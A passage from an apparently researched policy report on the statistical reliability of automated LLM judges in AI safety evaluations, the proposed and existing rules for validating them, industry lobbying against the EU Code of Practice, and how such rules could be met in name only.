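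That advantage depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity staying the same from one model to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen |
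|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 points |
| PPI++, separate expert labels for each model | +14.9 points |

The correction made the error much worse, and its confidence interval included no values that put Gemma ahead. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. Using separate labels for each model put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. A judge this poor is an extreme case, but Fiedler also found a false lead on maths questions, where J was moderate and the two models were almost equally accurate. Small differences between two models' unsafe rates could easily be false in the same way.

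Fiedler recommends that evaluation reports give sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, the number of human labels, and whether those labels are for outputs from the model under test. If the figures are poor, the developer should make a weaker claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the best result.

### A pass mark that allows for the judge's errors

A regulator often needs to know only whether a model is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It first converts the limit to the judge's scale. If the true unsafe rate must be below 10%, the original judge would report

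$$0.05 + (0.80 - 0.05) \times 0.10 = 0.125$$

or 12.5%, for a model exactly at the limit. The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so that a model at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The margin shrinks as the number of expert labels grows. With 10,000 judge labels, and with 5% of the expert-labelled answers unsafe, the pass marks are roughly:

| Expert labels | Reported unsafe rate must be below |
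|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% |
| 200 | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 11.0% |

The model in the example, with a reported rate of 8.75%, would fail with 100 expert labels and pass with 200. A developer confident in its model would have a good reason to pay for the second 100 labels, a reason that a quota of test questions doesn't provide. The regulator also doesn't have to specify how many experts to hire.

Feng and colleagues found that a safe model is considerably less likely to pass when the judge's error rates must be estimated than when they are known exactly. Versions of prediction-powered inference passed safe models more often, but they don't show whether the judge misses harm or raises false alarms. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses both error rates in its estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output, which would suit a judge that is reliable on violence but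 poor on advice.

All these methods treat the expert labels as correct. They also don't assess the questions, so if the questions are too easy, the measured unsafe rate will be wrong, however precise it is.

### Which rules exist and which are proposals

None of the laws and standards compared earlier requires a developer to publish its judge's sensitivity and specificity, or to measure them again for each new model and risk.

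| Rule | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the judge's error rates | Fiedler; Lee and colleagues | Researchers' recommendation |
| Validate the judge on each new model | Fiedler | Researcher's recommendation |
| Minimum number of human-graded answers | China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect as a recommended standard; graders need not be experts |
| Declare and justify assumptions | Barnett and Thiergart | Proposal |
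| Outside evaluators with appropriate access | EU Code of Practice | In effect for companies that sign, with exemptions |
| Good practice for automated benchmarks | NIST | Guidance; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Good practice for rigorous evaluations | RAND | Suggestions |

The EU's AI Office could probably ask for a judge's error rates already, but a published expectation would let developers plan for it.

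In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further, proposing that developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify each one and submit the justifications to outside experts. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the developer has considered every important way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task the test represents, and that the testers have brought out the model's full abilities. Predicting the dangers of future models requires seven more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart don't claim the list is complete, and the judge's accuracy, which isn't on it, would fit easily.

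Barnett and Thiergart think development should stop if a justification is inadequate. They also argue that nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions for AI systems that act on their own, since these systems might find ways to cause harm that no human tester would consider. Taken literally, the rule could therefore halt work on the most advanced models immediately. A milder version would let developers release a model but not cite the test as proof of safety. The paper says developers should probably run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions.

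Outside evaluators are the only one of these checks that EU rules already require, but the Code does not define the "appropriate" access they should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts to the model and read its output, and they receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they also get limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about it, and at the highest they get full access to both. To check a judge, evaluators mostly need the stored answers, the judge's instructions and its verdicts. An evaluator at the lowest level could therefore test the model thoroughly but be unable to check the developer's own grading.

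The guidance from NIST and RAND is voluntary. NIST isn't a regulator, so its guidance on automated benchmarks is binding only if a law or contract adopts it. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers benchmarks and human uplift studies, from design to documentation. Its suggestions are meant to promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, the three qualities the EU Code requires, so it is a natural reference for the AI Office in deciding what counts as a rigorous evaluation.

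### Industry's objections

Microsoft made some of the most detailed objections to the draft EU Code. Its German subsidiary sent its comments to the economics ministry in February and April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in Germany's official lobbying register.

The second draft would have committed developers to spending a specific percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment. Microsoft argued in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* that this would lock in current methods and discourage new techniques and "automation tools for challenges of scale, such as red teaming." It also said that reports every six months would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents.

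In its comments on the next version, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the EU to make outside assessment optional. It argued that few qualified assessors exist and that nobody has established how to tell whether their tests are valid. It objected to requirements such as a PhD for internal evaluators, because one team may design a test and another may run it. It also wanted developers to test only in languages they claim to support, because suitable tests in other languages are scarce.

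These documents are some evidence that safety budgets don't grow to meet new duties, since Microsoft complained that the Code would draw on "finite risk management resources." But a company lobbying against a rule has an obvious reason to say so. The February comments also suggest that Microsoft wanted to automate more of its testing anyway, and that a rule about staff hours would have made that harder. A mandate that requires human work can therefore slow the shift to automation.

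Twelve industry associations also found the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German association Bitkom, in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), welcomed the simpler final text but still warned of difficult risk assessments and a lot of bureaucracy. But seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act thought the drafters had already given away too much. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports their objection that assessing several risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary.

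In the final Code, outside evaluation stayed mandatory but gained exemptions, and a PhD became one of several ways to show competence.

American business groups had already raised similar points with their own government. *Required Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, lists the lack of standards and the cost to small firms as the main arguments against compulsory evaluation. The US Chamber of Commerce said an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Certification Working Group replied that this is modest compared with the cost of developing a system. That is surely true for a model that costs $100 million to train, but a small company adapting someone else's model might not be able to afford it. NTIA supported requirements "where warranted", because they check false claims and encourage people to build better evaluations. Charnock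 and colleagues respond to the worry that outside access could lead to leaks by proposing controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements of the kind other industries already use.

The complaint about credentials and staff hours is reasonable, since neither shows that a grade is correct. But Microsoft asked for rules about outcomes, and a judge's error rate is an outcome. A rule limiting that rate would still let developers choose their own staff and software. They would still have to pay for expert labels, and experts would still be scarce in fields such as virology.

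### Could these rules become boxes to tick?

A developer could meet a duty to publish error rates by testing its judge on obvious cases. A sensitivity of 98% means little if the unsafe answers were all step-by-step instructions for building a bomb. The developer could also adjust the judge's instructions until the judge did well on the validation answers, then report its score on those same answers. Publishing a confidence interval wouldn't expose either problem. It would help more if an outsider chose the validation answers after the developer had finalized the judge's instructions.

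Validation on each new model is easy to do badly for the same reasons. It also costs more with every release, so developers are tempted to label only a few answers and declare that the error rates haven't changed. Ten unsafe answers are too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 55%. A rule could let developers reuse old error rates only if they have enough new labels to rule out a large change.

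A minimum number of expert labels is the easiest requirement to satisfy in name only. If 95% of the answers are plain refusals, only about ten of 200 labels are useful, and a developer can choose the least demanding qualified experts. China's minimum has this weakness because it sets how many answers humans must grade but not what the developer must learn from them. The test designed by Feng and colleagues is harder to satisfy in name only, because labels that leave the judge's error rates uncertain make the pass mark stricter. Its weak point is the choice of experts, so a regulator could have a second expert, whom the developer doesn't pay, relabel a tenth of the sample.

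Developers could start copying their declared assumptions from one report to the next. Outside review makes this less likely, but only if reviewers are willing to reject poor justifications. They may well hesitate if a rejection means that a company must stop developing its model. A smaller penalty, such as losing the right to cite that test in a safety report, might be used more often and so have more effect.

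Outside evaluation becomes a formality if the evaluators have only a few days and just rerun the developer's automated tests, because they would repeat the automated judge's mistakes and seem to confirm the result. Even a short visit is useful if the evaluators bring experts to regrade a sample of stored answers, especially those the judge passed.

A developer can document every stage of an evaluation exactly as voluntary guidance from RAND or NIST suggests and still use an automated judge that misses half the harm. If a regulator accepts that documentation as proof of quality, it could make a bad judge harder to challenge.
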